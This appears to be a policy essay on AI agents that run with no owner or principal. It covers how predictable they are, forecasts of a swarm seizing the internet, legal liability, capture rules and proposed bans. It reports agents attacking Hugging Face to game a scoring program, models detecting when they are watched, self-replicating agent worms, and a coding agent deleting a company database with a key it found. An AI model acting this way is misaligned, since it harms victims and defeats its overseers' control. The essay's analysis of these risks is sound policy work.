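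Predicting that Kasparov will win depends on knowing that he is stronger and that he is trying to win. In a variant called losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. If his opponent doesn't know which game he is playing, she can't predict how the board will look at the end. She could predict a beginner's final board better, because it would probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, whereas Kasparov will achieve whichever goal he has. When an agent's goal is unknown, greater ability makes both its moves and the outcome harder to predict.

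How well people can foresee what an independent agent will bring about depends on how much they know about its goals. Someone wrote the film archive's goal down, and its website shows what it does. An agent that has revised its own instructions for a year, or whose founder never published them, is more like Kasparov playing a game the spectators don't know. Outsiders can still expect a capable agent to hold on to means such as money and computing power, but a bank can't infer from this whether the agent will get the money by selling translations or by emptying accounts.

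It is also easy to exaggerate how far today's agents exceed people. Vinge distinguished a mind that only thinks faster from one that thinks better, and doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would ever reach a human insight. The July attack on Hugging Face was surprising in large part because the agents were fast and numerous, and nobody at OpenAI was reading their messages. Once METR's investigators had the records, they could follow the agents' reasoning, and the agents had been wrong about the scoring program. People failed to foresee the attack mainly because they lacked information that better monitoring could have supplied.

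A much more capable agent may still be predictable in some ways. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes a post pointing out that ants cannot understand people but still manage to anticipate some of what people do. On this view, people might use general principles such as natural selection to make simple predictions about far more capable minds. For example, an independent agent that can't pay for its computing will stop running, however capable it is.

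*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) offers a mathematical argument for unpredictability. Its theorem concerns whether an agent and its environment will ever reach a state with a given property. For any agent that meets the paper's definition of autonomy, there is at least one such property for which no computer program can give the right answer for every starting state. Software testing has remained useful even though Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. The theorem likewise leaves open whether someone can predict most properties of a particular agent, or what it will do in the next few days.

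An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are getting so good at recognising when people are watching or controlling them that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints. If so, developers can't learn how an independent agent will behave by testing it before release, because people watch and control the agent during the test. "Almost nothing" is probably too strong. Records from real incidents show what agents did when they thought nobody would notice, and anyone can see the payments an agent makes from a wallet on a public blockchain, but developers get this evidence only after the agent has been released.

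### What still limits the outcome

Even when nobody can predict what will happen, many outcomes are impossible or very unlikely. Ball calls it fortunate that language models, unlike most software, cost a significant amount to run. He thinks this cost is the only limit on copying that is built into the technology, and expects that people will have to create most other limits.

Even without understanding agents' plans, people can predict that a billion agents would not run unnoticed, because they would use so much electricity. Altman put the electricity for an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, an agent making one request every ten seconds would use about 120 watts, and a million of them would use roughly 120 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Agents usually send longer requests than people chatting do, so the real figure would be higher. A billion such agents would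 need well over 100 large power stations.

Cost is a less reliable limit. Altman expects the cost of AI to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the agent in this example would then cost about 30 cents a day to run, compared with $15 a day for the server alone in the earlier freelance example. Even if the total number of agents is limited, a few can still do great harm, and a single agent that breaks into a hospital can be disastrous for it.

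Institutions also slow AI's effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of these effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still expect those capabilities to improve quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. An agent may write a contract in seconds, for example, and then wait three weeks for a company to approve a new supplier. Their argument applies best to agents that need customers, accounts and permissions. It applies less well to an agent running on stolen computers, which needs no one's permission, although it can only spread to computers running software it can break into.

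People can also misuse the word "unforeseeable" to defend opposite policies. A company can argue that nobody should write rules yet because nobody knows what they should contain, while an activist can argue that any measure is justified because anything might happen. Neither conclusion follows without some judgement about which outcomes are more likely or more serious.

Calling the future inevitable is a related mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," and argues that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the target of Karpf's essay, agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies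 choose to do.

Ball calls the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable. He has some grounds for expecting it, since people, some of them wealthy, have told him they intend to release swarms of such agents. His confidence that they will exist is consistent with his uncertainty about how many there will be and how many will turn to crime.

### Forecasts with dates

Writers who say the future will become impossible to foresee still predict when that will happen, which they can do without knowing what will follow. Vinge and Clark both give dates, as does Ray Kurzweil (cited in Fortune, 2026), whose 2005 book helped to popularise the singularity. The most alarming recent forecast about agents is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay that calls for slower AI development.

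| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the twentieth century. | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive within 30 years, and a date before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise. | The 30 years ended in 2023, but the wider range is still open. |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | AI will reach human level around 2029, and people will essentially merge with computers around 2045. | Open |
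| Altman, 2025 | Systems that find new insights are likely in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks may come in 2027. | Right about 2026, when AI systems solved open problems in mathematics; 2027 is open. |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2027 (30%) or 2028 (60%). | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6–12 months. | Open until September 2027 |

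Clark's forecast is the most useful of these because he gives probabilities and says what would change his mind. If no AI system can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. A single forecast of 60% can't be right or wrong, but someone who makes many of them can check whether about six in ten come true.

Amodei's warning is harder to score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes the full passage, in which Amodei expresses a "worry" that a more capable version of the July swarm could seize the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of infected computers under common control. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei gives no probability and says only what such a swarm could do, not what it will do. If September 2027 passes without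 such an attack, he could say that the capability existed but nobody used it. He could also say that his warning worked, since he meant it to persuade companies to slow down.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Karpf, who grants that the concern is genuine, notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it has no bearing on whether a botnet could take over the internet.

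In the Associated Press report *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) put the forecast to several sceptics. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. Both may well be right about July, but neither point shows that a future swarm would be harmless, since a company could also lose control of a more capable swarm through negligence.

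John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers a takeover unlikely any time soon. He says the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. The replication experiments provide some evidence of this, and Clark writes in *Import AI 467*, based on one laboratory prototype, that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here".

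Thickstun's stronger argument is that the most capable models need huge data centres, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. The worm in the replication experiments used a model small enough for one graphics processor, but its targets had known weaknesses. So the disagreement is largely about how soon a model that fits on ordinary stolen hardware will be able to defeat ordinary defences. That should depend on how quickly small open-weight models improve and how quickly people repair their software. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water plants can take years to do so.

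Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes a way around this difficulty. An agent could rent computing from a cloud company, or run unnoticed on computing that another customer pays for, and its original developer could not then shut it down. But the agent would depend on large data centres whose owners can cut it off once they know it is there, so it would be easier to stop than a botnet spread across millions of homes.

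Amodei and Thickstun may disagree less than they appear to. Someone who put the probability of a takeover within a year at 10% could call it unlikely and still be very worried. A 10% chance of $300 billion in damage would be an expected loss of $30 billion, though this calculation is weak because the 10% is invented.

### Deciding without a forecast

The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty explains what is wrong with the invented 10%. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for situations in which people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for those in which they can't. An insurer faces risk when it covers 100,000 houses against fire, because it has records of how often houses burn. Nobody has such records for a world with independent agents in it. Many statisticians reject the distinction because anyone can say what odds they would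 accept on a bet, as Clark does. But a bettor's 60% deserves less trust than an insurer's. Under uncertainty, a policy that works tolerably well across the whole range of plausible outcomes is safer than one that is right only if the figure is accurate.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct and a serious effort to find out early when they are wrong.

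For independent agents, this applies most clearly to the order of steps. The collector who built the film archive could have kept a working password for a year and destroyed it later if all went well. Instead, she destroyed it on the first day, which she couldn't undo. An owner can always make a delegated agent independent, but there may be no way to do the reverse. Somebody has to look after a password that is kept, and it could be stolen, but these drawbacks are small and easy to estimate, unlike the harm from an agent that nobody can recall.

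Governments can follow the same principle by giving new rules an expiry date, or by trying them on a small scale first. A paper on American strategy by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 473*, recommends spending money now to keep options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future advises wide margins of error and building the capacity to adapt. But keeping options open can become an excuse for never choosing, and some options disappear while people wait.

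Early measurement can make Collingridge's dilemma less severe. With 1,000 agents and a growth rate somewhere between −5% and +5% a day, a forecast for day 100 is useless. By day 14, however, there would be 488 agents at the lowest rate and 1,980 at the highest, and even a count that might be wrong by 25% in either direction could tell these apart. The population would at worst double in those two weeks, whereas in 100 days it could grow more than 130-fold. Early measurement only helps if somebody counts the agents and the agents don't hide from the count. Change must also be slow enough to measure, but in July most of the agents on the message board joined the attack within hours.

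Counting is also useless unless people have decided what result would make them act. Some warning signs follow directly from the evidence so far:

- An open-weight model copies itself onto ordinary computers that no researcher has made vulnerable.
- An agent with no principal covers its costs for several months by ordinary work.
- Copies of an agent reappear faster than hosting companies can remove them.

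If hosting companies and governments agree in advance how to respond to each of these signs, they can start responding the day it appears. Otherwise they will spend the first weeks arguing about what the sign means, and a population of agents growing 5% a day doubles in about two weeks.

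## Who is liable when an agent has no principal

A court decides who pays for harm after the harm has happened, so it does not have to forecast what an agent will do. But it needs somebody it can order to pay, and an agent without a principal may leave nobody. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so that case illustrates well how liability works when there is somebody to hold liable.

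### When there is a company to sue

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The other concerns public nuisances, which unreasonably interfere with something everyone has a right to. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses an internet-connected computer.

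Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The details of the attack surprised even specialists, but that doesn't necessarily defeat his claim, because courts usually consider whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

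OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

Judges disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. California's courts held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, decades after they or their predecessors had promoted it. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend the law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. Hugging Face might get nothing even if Bonta wins completely, since he is suing on behalf of the public and the remedies in the complaint's title don't include damages for the victim, but it could bring its own claim. P.A. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, writes in *The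 OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026) that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

Some claims are hard to win even when it is clear whom to sue. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also warns that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

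The day after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, gives more detail. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

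The rule for developers would largely solve Ohm's problem, because prosecutors could rely on what a company should have known instead of what it intended. However, the bill covers only hacking, and its rule for operators assumes that the agent has an operator. It may also struggle to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

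Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law should be tried first. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Ferguson sees an agent as a tool, and thinks that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. No court has adopted this view, but he may soon apply it as an enforcer. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

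An agent can break its instructions while people remain responsible for the access it had. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. It was able to do this because it found a digital key in an unrelated file that allowed the deletion. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the records showed it following its instructions. The PocketOS agent did not follow its instructions, but the case supports Ferguson's conclusion better than his own reasoning does.

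His view is harder to apply to an agent with no principal, because whoever instructed the tool may have done so years ago and left no name. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. That standard would protect some of the remaining defendants, such as developers of open-weight models, who often don't know who their users are.

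### The argument that there is a gap

The argument that independent agents create a liability gap has five steps:

1. A victim gets compensation only from a defendant whom the victim can find, who owed the victim a legal duty, and who can pay.
2. Software is not a legal person, so the agent cannot be that defendant.
3. For some independent agents, no developer, deployer or former owner meets all three conditions.
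4. So some of the harm these agents do goes unpaid.
5. Nobody has a financial reason to prevent harm that nobody will have to pay for, so more of it happens.

Step 1 is too strong as stated. Fraud victims sometimes recover their money from a bank or an insurer without anyone finding the fraudster. But unless the bank or insurer can recover that money from a wrongdoer, the gap remains, and the bank or insurer bears the loss instead of the victim.

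Step 2 is correct, although an agent might act through a company that is a legal person. But it matters less than it seems to, because courts can proceed against property when they have no person to proceed against. Under maritime law, an unpaid supplier can have a ship arrested and sold while its owner is on another continent. American prosecutors file forfeiture cases against money itself, which explains case names like *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. A court can likewise reach an agent's wallet if there is money in it.

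Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Independence alone doesn't put an agent in this category. The collector who released the film archive, for example, would be easy to find and might be wealthy, so an injured party could at least try to show that she owed a duty. An agent that has a principal can still leave a gap if the principal is bankrupt or well hidden. Lopez's example of the troubling case is an imaginary agent called Lucy, which starts on, say, a teenager's laptop, then creates a wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. He acknowledges that nobody has documented such a system but says that no current technology would prevent it. He may be right that nothing would stop Lucy from moving, but paying the server's rent every month would be harder.

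Many people who lose money to a human fraudster overseas never recover it, so uncompensated harm is not unique to AI agents. But a human fraudster has reason to fear arrest and an agent doesn't, so deterrence has to work on people, either before they release an agent or while they are selling it services.

### A fraud with no fraudster to sue

Suppose that in 2032 a bicycle shop pays $40,000 by bank transfer to an online wholesaler for electric-bike batteries, and the batteries never arrive. The wholesaler is an AI agent running on an open-weight model. Someone released it anonymously in 2027 with a cryptocurrency wallet and an instruction to make money selling bicycle parts. For four years it sold real parts. Then its margins shrank, and it started taking orders for goods it didn't have. It has taken $40,000 from each of 25 shops, or $1 million in total, and spent most of it on advertising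 and computing. About $60,000 is left in the wallet.

The shop's lawyer might begin with the company that trained the model, which is rich and easy to find. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the developer owed the shop a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. The duty would be hard to establish because American courts generally don't make a careless stranger pay for a purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. She would also have to identify a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have added, which is difficult because a dishonest wholesaler can use the same email-writing ability as an honest one. The developer would dispute causation by arguing that somebody else built the agent, perhaps retrained the model, and started it running five years earlier.

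She could avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that the model was a defective product. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, among Florida's claims over harm from ChatGPT. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. But traditional product liability also focuses on injuries and property damage, so the bicycle shop might gain little from strict liability or the bill.

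The releaser is a more natural defendant, but the shop doesn't know who released the agent. In California, a plaintiff can sue unknown people under placeholder names and add the real names later. Bonta's complaint also names "Does 1-100" alongside OpenAI. The lawyer could then demand records from the company that rented out the agent's first server, or trace the first payment into the agent's wallet.

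If the search identified the releaser, she would still need a legal claim. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and the releaser only told the agent to sell bicycle parts. Negligence looks more promising, because it seems careless to release an agent that handles other people's money without keeping a way to stop it, and it is predictable that an unsupervised business might cheat its customers. But the rule about purely financial losses would be an issue again, and the releaser may have almost nothing to pay her with.

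The cloud host rented the agent a server for $15 a day. Hosts generally have no duty to check what their customers are doing, and in the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from most claims over content that another "person or entity" created. It is an open question whether this protection covers content from an agent that belongs to no person or entity.

Even without that protection, the lawyer would have to prove that the host knew about the fraud and took a culpable part in it. The US Supreme Court required something similar in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a terrorism case against social media companies, and held that providing an ordinary service to a bad customer was not enough. Her best evidence would be an earlier victim's complaint that reached the host in March, if the host was still renting to the agent when the bicycle shop paid in June.

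A payment service converted the shop's dollars into cryptocurrency and sent them to the wallet. Unlike the host, it had a legal duty to know its customer, so it must have either skipped the identity check or accepted a false identity. But American courts don't let private victims sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main source of that duty, so the lawyer would have to show that the service owed a duty to a shop that was not its customer. In practice, how the shop paid matters more. If it used a credit card, it could probably have disputed the charge and recovered its money, leaving the payment service with the loss.

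The remaining source of compensation is the $60,000 in the agent's wallet. English courts can freeze stolen cryptocurrency before anyone knows who holds it. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer that had paid a ransom in bitcoin traced most of the money to an exchange, and the judge froze it there. The shop's lawyer would have to prove that the money in the wallet came from the fraud, and the public record of payments would help her. She would also need someone who could hand it over. If the only key to the wallet is inside a sealed processor, that would have to be an exchange the agent uses, or a company that issues a digital currency and can freeze it. Even if she recovered all of the money, sharing it equally among 25 shops would give each one $2,400, or 6% of its loss.

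### Making somebody pay

The bicycle shop cannot find whoever released the agent, the developer and the host probably owed it no duty, and the wallet doesn't contain enough money. Each proposal for closing the liability gap would change one of these facts.

Under **strict liability for release**, anyone who starts an agent without keeping the power to stop it would have to pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The common law already holds the keeper of a tiger liable on this basis. The shop's lawyer would no longer have to prove carelessness, and legislators could extend the rule to financial losses. Strict liability would also have given the film collector a good reason to keep a working password.

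But strict liability affects only releasers whom victims can find, and it gives releasers more reason to hide. Suppose that a releaser owns $100,000, that her agent does $1 million of harm, and that victims who sue for negligence win half the time. If she uses her own name, she can expect to lose $50,000. If she is anonymous and has a 10% chance of discovery, she can expect to lose $5,000, so hiding saves her $45,000. Under strict liability, victims who sue always win, so she can expect to lose $100,000 if she uses her own name and $10,000 if she is anonymous. Hiding now saves her $90,000. If she is anonymous, she also would not spend $15,000 on a precaution that would prevent the whole $1 million of harm, because she expects to lose only $10,000 without it.

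Who is strictly liable also depends on what counts as release. If it includes publishing a model's weights, a developer would be liable for every agent anyone builds with them, even though it couldn't recall the file and may have charged nothing for it. Many developers would stop publishing, and universities and small companies would lose models they can run themselves. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, thinks open ones are more likely to do the opposite. Limiting strict liability to the person who starts the agent would spare open-weight developers, but that person is the hardest defendant to find.

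**Duties on companies that enable or profit from an agent** avoid the search for whoever is behind it, because hosts and payment services can be found and can pay. Britain already imposes such a duty for bank-transfer fraud. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms there have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for most such losses, up to £85,000, even if nobody has identified the fraudster. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A British bicycle shop with four employees would probably have recovered its money if it had paid into a British account, since the rules don't cover transfers abroad or payments in cryptocurrency. In the US Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

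Deciding how much an enabler should pay is difficult. Five years of rent at $15 a day comes to about $27,000, so a host that gave up everything it earned from the agent would cover less than 3% of the shops' losses. If it had to pay the full $1 million, one bad customer would wipe out five years of revenue from about 37 customers paying the same rent. The host would then turn away anyone it couldn't easily identify, including many harmless people, and the agent might move to a decentralised network with no company in charge. A duty to act after a credible complaint is a reasonable compromise, though it would protect only the later shops and not the first.

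**Seizing the agent's funds** requires no defendant and puts pressure on hidden owners. In an American forfeiture case, anyone who wants the money back must come forward and state an interest in it, so a hidden owner has to reveal themselves or lose the money. The designer of an agent can respond by having it hold little money at any one time, or only currencies that no company can freeze. Seizure also risks taking innocent people's property. American police have often used forfeiture to take cash from people whom prosecutors never charged with a crime, and an agent's wallet may contain deposits from honest customers.

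**An insurance pool** would compensate victims when no one else can. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which drivers fund through their premiums, compensates victims of uninsured drivers and untraced hit-and-run drivers. A levy on cloud computing might fund a similar pool for victims of independent agents. If such agents did $50 million of harm a year and the levy applied to $100 billion of computing, a rate of 0.05% would cover the harm, adding 50 cents to a $1,000 bill.

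But someone injured by a car can usually show that a car hit him. The bicycle shop would have to show that an agent cheated it, not a human, and that the agent had no principal. A failed search for a principal would not prove that there was none. The pool might end up paying for all untraceable online fraud, at a far higher cost. A flat levy would also charge careful hosts as much as careless ones, so nobody would have a reason to prevent harm unless the pool charged more to companies with bad records.

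### Letting someone capture the agent

Frank Fagan, a professor at South Texas College of Law Houston, proposes creating a new owner when the original one is missing. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a newsletter that software writes, sends out and collects payment for. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running and bringing in money.

Fagan is concerned mainly with tax. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that people could program an AI system to serve them, then "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". That would give the ownerless system an advantage over honest competitors. At a tax rate of 21%, a company has to make a profit of $12.66 to keep $10, while ownerless software has to make only $10. If their services are equally good, the software can charge less and could eventually drive the company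 out of business. Cowen's example also shows why it can be dangerous to let people escape their obligations by disclaiming an agent, since anyone who expects a tax bill or a lawsuit would do it.

Fagan's solution comes from two old rules of property law. Under accession, ownership follows a connection to something a person already owns, so the owner of a cow also owns its calf. He would apply this rule to any agent that is traceable to its creator. He would also apply it to an untraceable agent on a server used by only one person or company, who would become its owner. Under first possession, an unowned thing goes to the first person who takes it, as a fish does to whoever catches it. This rule would apply to untraceable agents on a large cloud service, and the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the owner. If capturing an agent costs more than the agent is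 worth, a government or a charity could pay a bounty.

For the agent that sells bicycle parts, the results depend on whether the new owner takes on its debts. Suppose that it could return to honest trade and clear $17 a day, about $6,200 a year, and that capturing it would cost $20,000. A captor who started with no debts would recover the cost in a little over three years, so somebody might try. If the captor also had to repay the 25 shops, nobody would do it without a bounty of close to $1 million. Letting the captor off the old debts therefore seems better. The capture itself would do nothing for the 25 shops, but their claim on the wallet could survive, and any shop the agent harmed later would have somebody to sue.

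The biggest objection is that the rule rewards people for breaking into computers. A captor has to get past the agent's defences on a machine that belongs to a cloud company, which may be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The captor may also be wrong that the agent has no owner. Some owners are merely inactive, and letting strangers take their agents would legalise theft from anyone who stopped paying attention for a few months. A court could require public notice and a waiting period before the captor gained title, as many places do with lost property, but the agent could go on defrauding shops in the meantime.

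First possession also works best for things that only one person can hold. If an agent had 96 copies with the same memory and bank account, 96 people could each capture one, or one person could capture a single copy while the other 95 remained free. If an agent's keys are inside sealed processors, nobody may be able to gain decrypted access, so the rule would work worst on the agents that are hardest to shut down.

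Bounties could also increase the number of ownerless agents. If a government paid $10,000 for each capture and an agent cost $500 to set up, people could release agents anonymously and then arrange to catch them. The government could refuse to pay for any agent released after the scheme began, but then nobody would have a reason to go after the new ones.

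## Whether to ban independent agents or give them legal standing

Liability rules and bounties deal with independent agents one at a time, after somebody has released them. A government could instead forbid people to create or support such agents. It could also give agents legal status, so that a bicycle shop cheated by one could sue a defendant with an address and a bank account. It could do both, because a ban would not settle what to do with agents already running.

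### The case for prohibition

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should always keep some control over the AI systems they build. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later.

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems in five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys and research, identified 14 values at stake, and asked how the benefits and risks change from level to level.

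Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the amount of help an agent can give. The risks to privacy, safety and security grow too, and the security risk rises most at the top level. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and can create a vulnerability that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of the top level to weigh against these harms. They also recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems, whereas an agent without a principal has nobody in a position to call it off.

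The paper sorts claims about agents and does not measure how much harm each level causes. Its top level, agents that can write and run their own code, also differs slightly from independence. A delegated agent can do this while its owner keeps a way to stop it, as many commercial coding agents do, and the film archive could be independent while using only the tools its founder gave it. Read literally, a ban on the top level could cover useful software that people control and miss some agents that nobody controls. But the paper's reasoning still applies to independent agents, because Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the ability to say no, and nobody has the authority to say no to an independent agent.

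Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, reached a similar view in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He was worried about systems that seem conscious because he expected people to start campaigning for their rights. An agent with its own money and legal status would presumably seem more conscious, so his argument counts against personhood as well as independence.

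### What a ban could cover

| Forbidden act | Who would have to obey | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building an agent that can run without a principal | Developers of models and agent software | Delegated agents use the same software. |
| Releasing or abandoning an agent | Owners and deployers | Some releasers are anonymous, and some owners die or forget. |
| Hosting an agent that has no principal | Cloud companies and people who rent out machines | A host often can't tell who is behind a customer. |
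| Trading with such an agent | Customers, job sites and payment services | The ban also cuts off lawful income. |

A ban on building independent agents would intervene earliest but would be the hardest to draft. Legislators could target features that lock out the deployer, such as keys that exist only inside a sealed processor, but these features also have legitimate uses, such as processing medical records that the machine's owner shouldn't see.

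A ban on release could add prison to strict liability. A releaser with $100,000 can't lose more than that in a lawsuit, whatever harm her agent does, but she could still be imprisoned. The police would have to find her first. The ban also wouldn't cover the owner of the travel firm, who never decided to release anything. To cover that case, the law would have to make owners switch off their agents before closing a business, much as a closing factory has to dispose of its chemicals.

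Bans on hosting independent agents or trading with them apply to companies that the police can find, and they work the same way however an agent lost its principal. They also make it harder for an agent to earn money legally, which is why Dean Ball objects to a total ban.

### Ball's argument against a total ban

Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to do serious harm, but he thinks that banning all of them would probably be a mistake. His argument runs as follows:

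1. Self-sovereign agents will exist whatever governments forbid.
2. Some of them will be lawful, and some will be useful.
3. A total ban would shut the lawful ones out of legitimate work and push them towards crime.
4. So a total ban may do more harm than a policy of pursuing only the criminals.

He compares such a ban to the American war on drugs, which made many of the problems of drug production and trafficking worse.

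Ball's evidence for the first premise is that people have told him they intend to release such agents, and that the traits that make agents useful also help them survive alone. This is a good reason to expect some independent agents, but the argument needs more, because an imperfect ban can still reduce their number. In the earlier example, agents copied themselves at a rate of 0.5 a day and defenders removed them at 0.4 a day, so a new line of agents had a 20% chance of surviving. If people released ten such agents a year, about two lines would survive. A ban that deterred half of the releasers and raised the takedown rate to 0.45 would reduce this to one line every two years. At a takedown rate of 0.5 or more, every line would eventually die out, even if people kept releasing agents illegally.

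Drugs are also only one precedent. An international ban ended nearly all production of gases that destroy the ozone layer, although in the 2010s scientists found that factories in eastern China were still making one of them, CFC-11. It helped that refrigerator makers could buy other coolants, whereas heroin users have no lawful substitute. Customers of independent agents do have one, since a delegated agent can do the same translation or write the same code. But the availability of substitutes won't stop people who release agents as a performance or out of conviction, which are the motives Ball has heard.

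The second premise is plausible but untested, because nobody has documented a self-sovereign agent of either kind. Ball thinks lawful agents might provide services very cheaply, much as trees produce oxygen by staying alive. But a delegated agent running on the same model would have similar costs, so customers of an independent agent would save only the owner's profit. Permanence is a clearer benefit, since the film archive has no owner who could sell it or give in to a censor. An agent that is lawful now may not stay lawful, though, just as the wholesaler sold real bicycle parts for four years before it started cheating.

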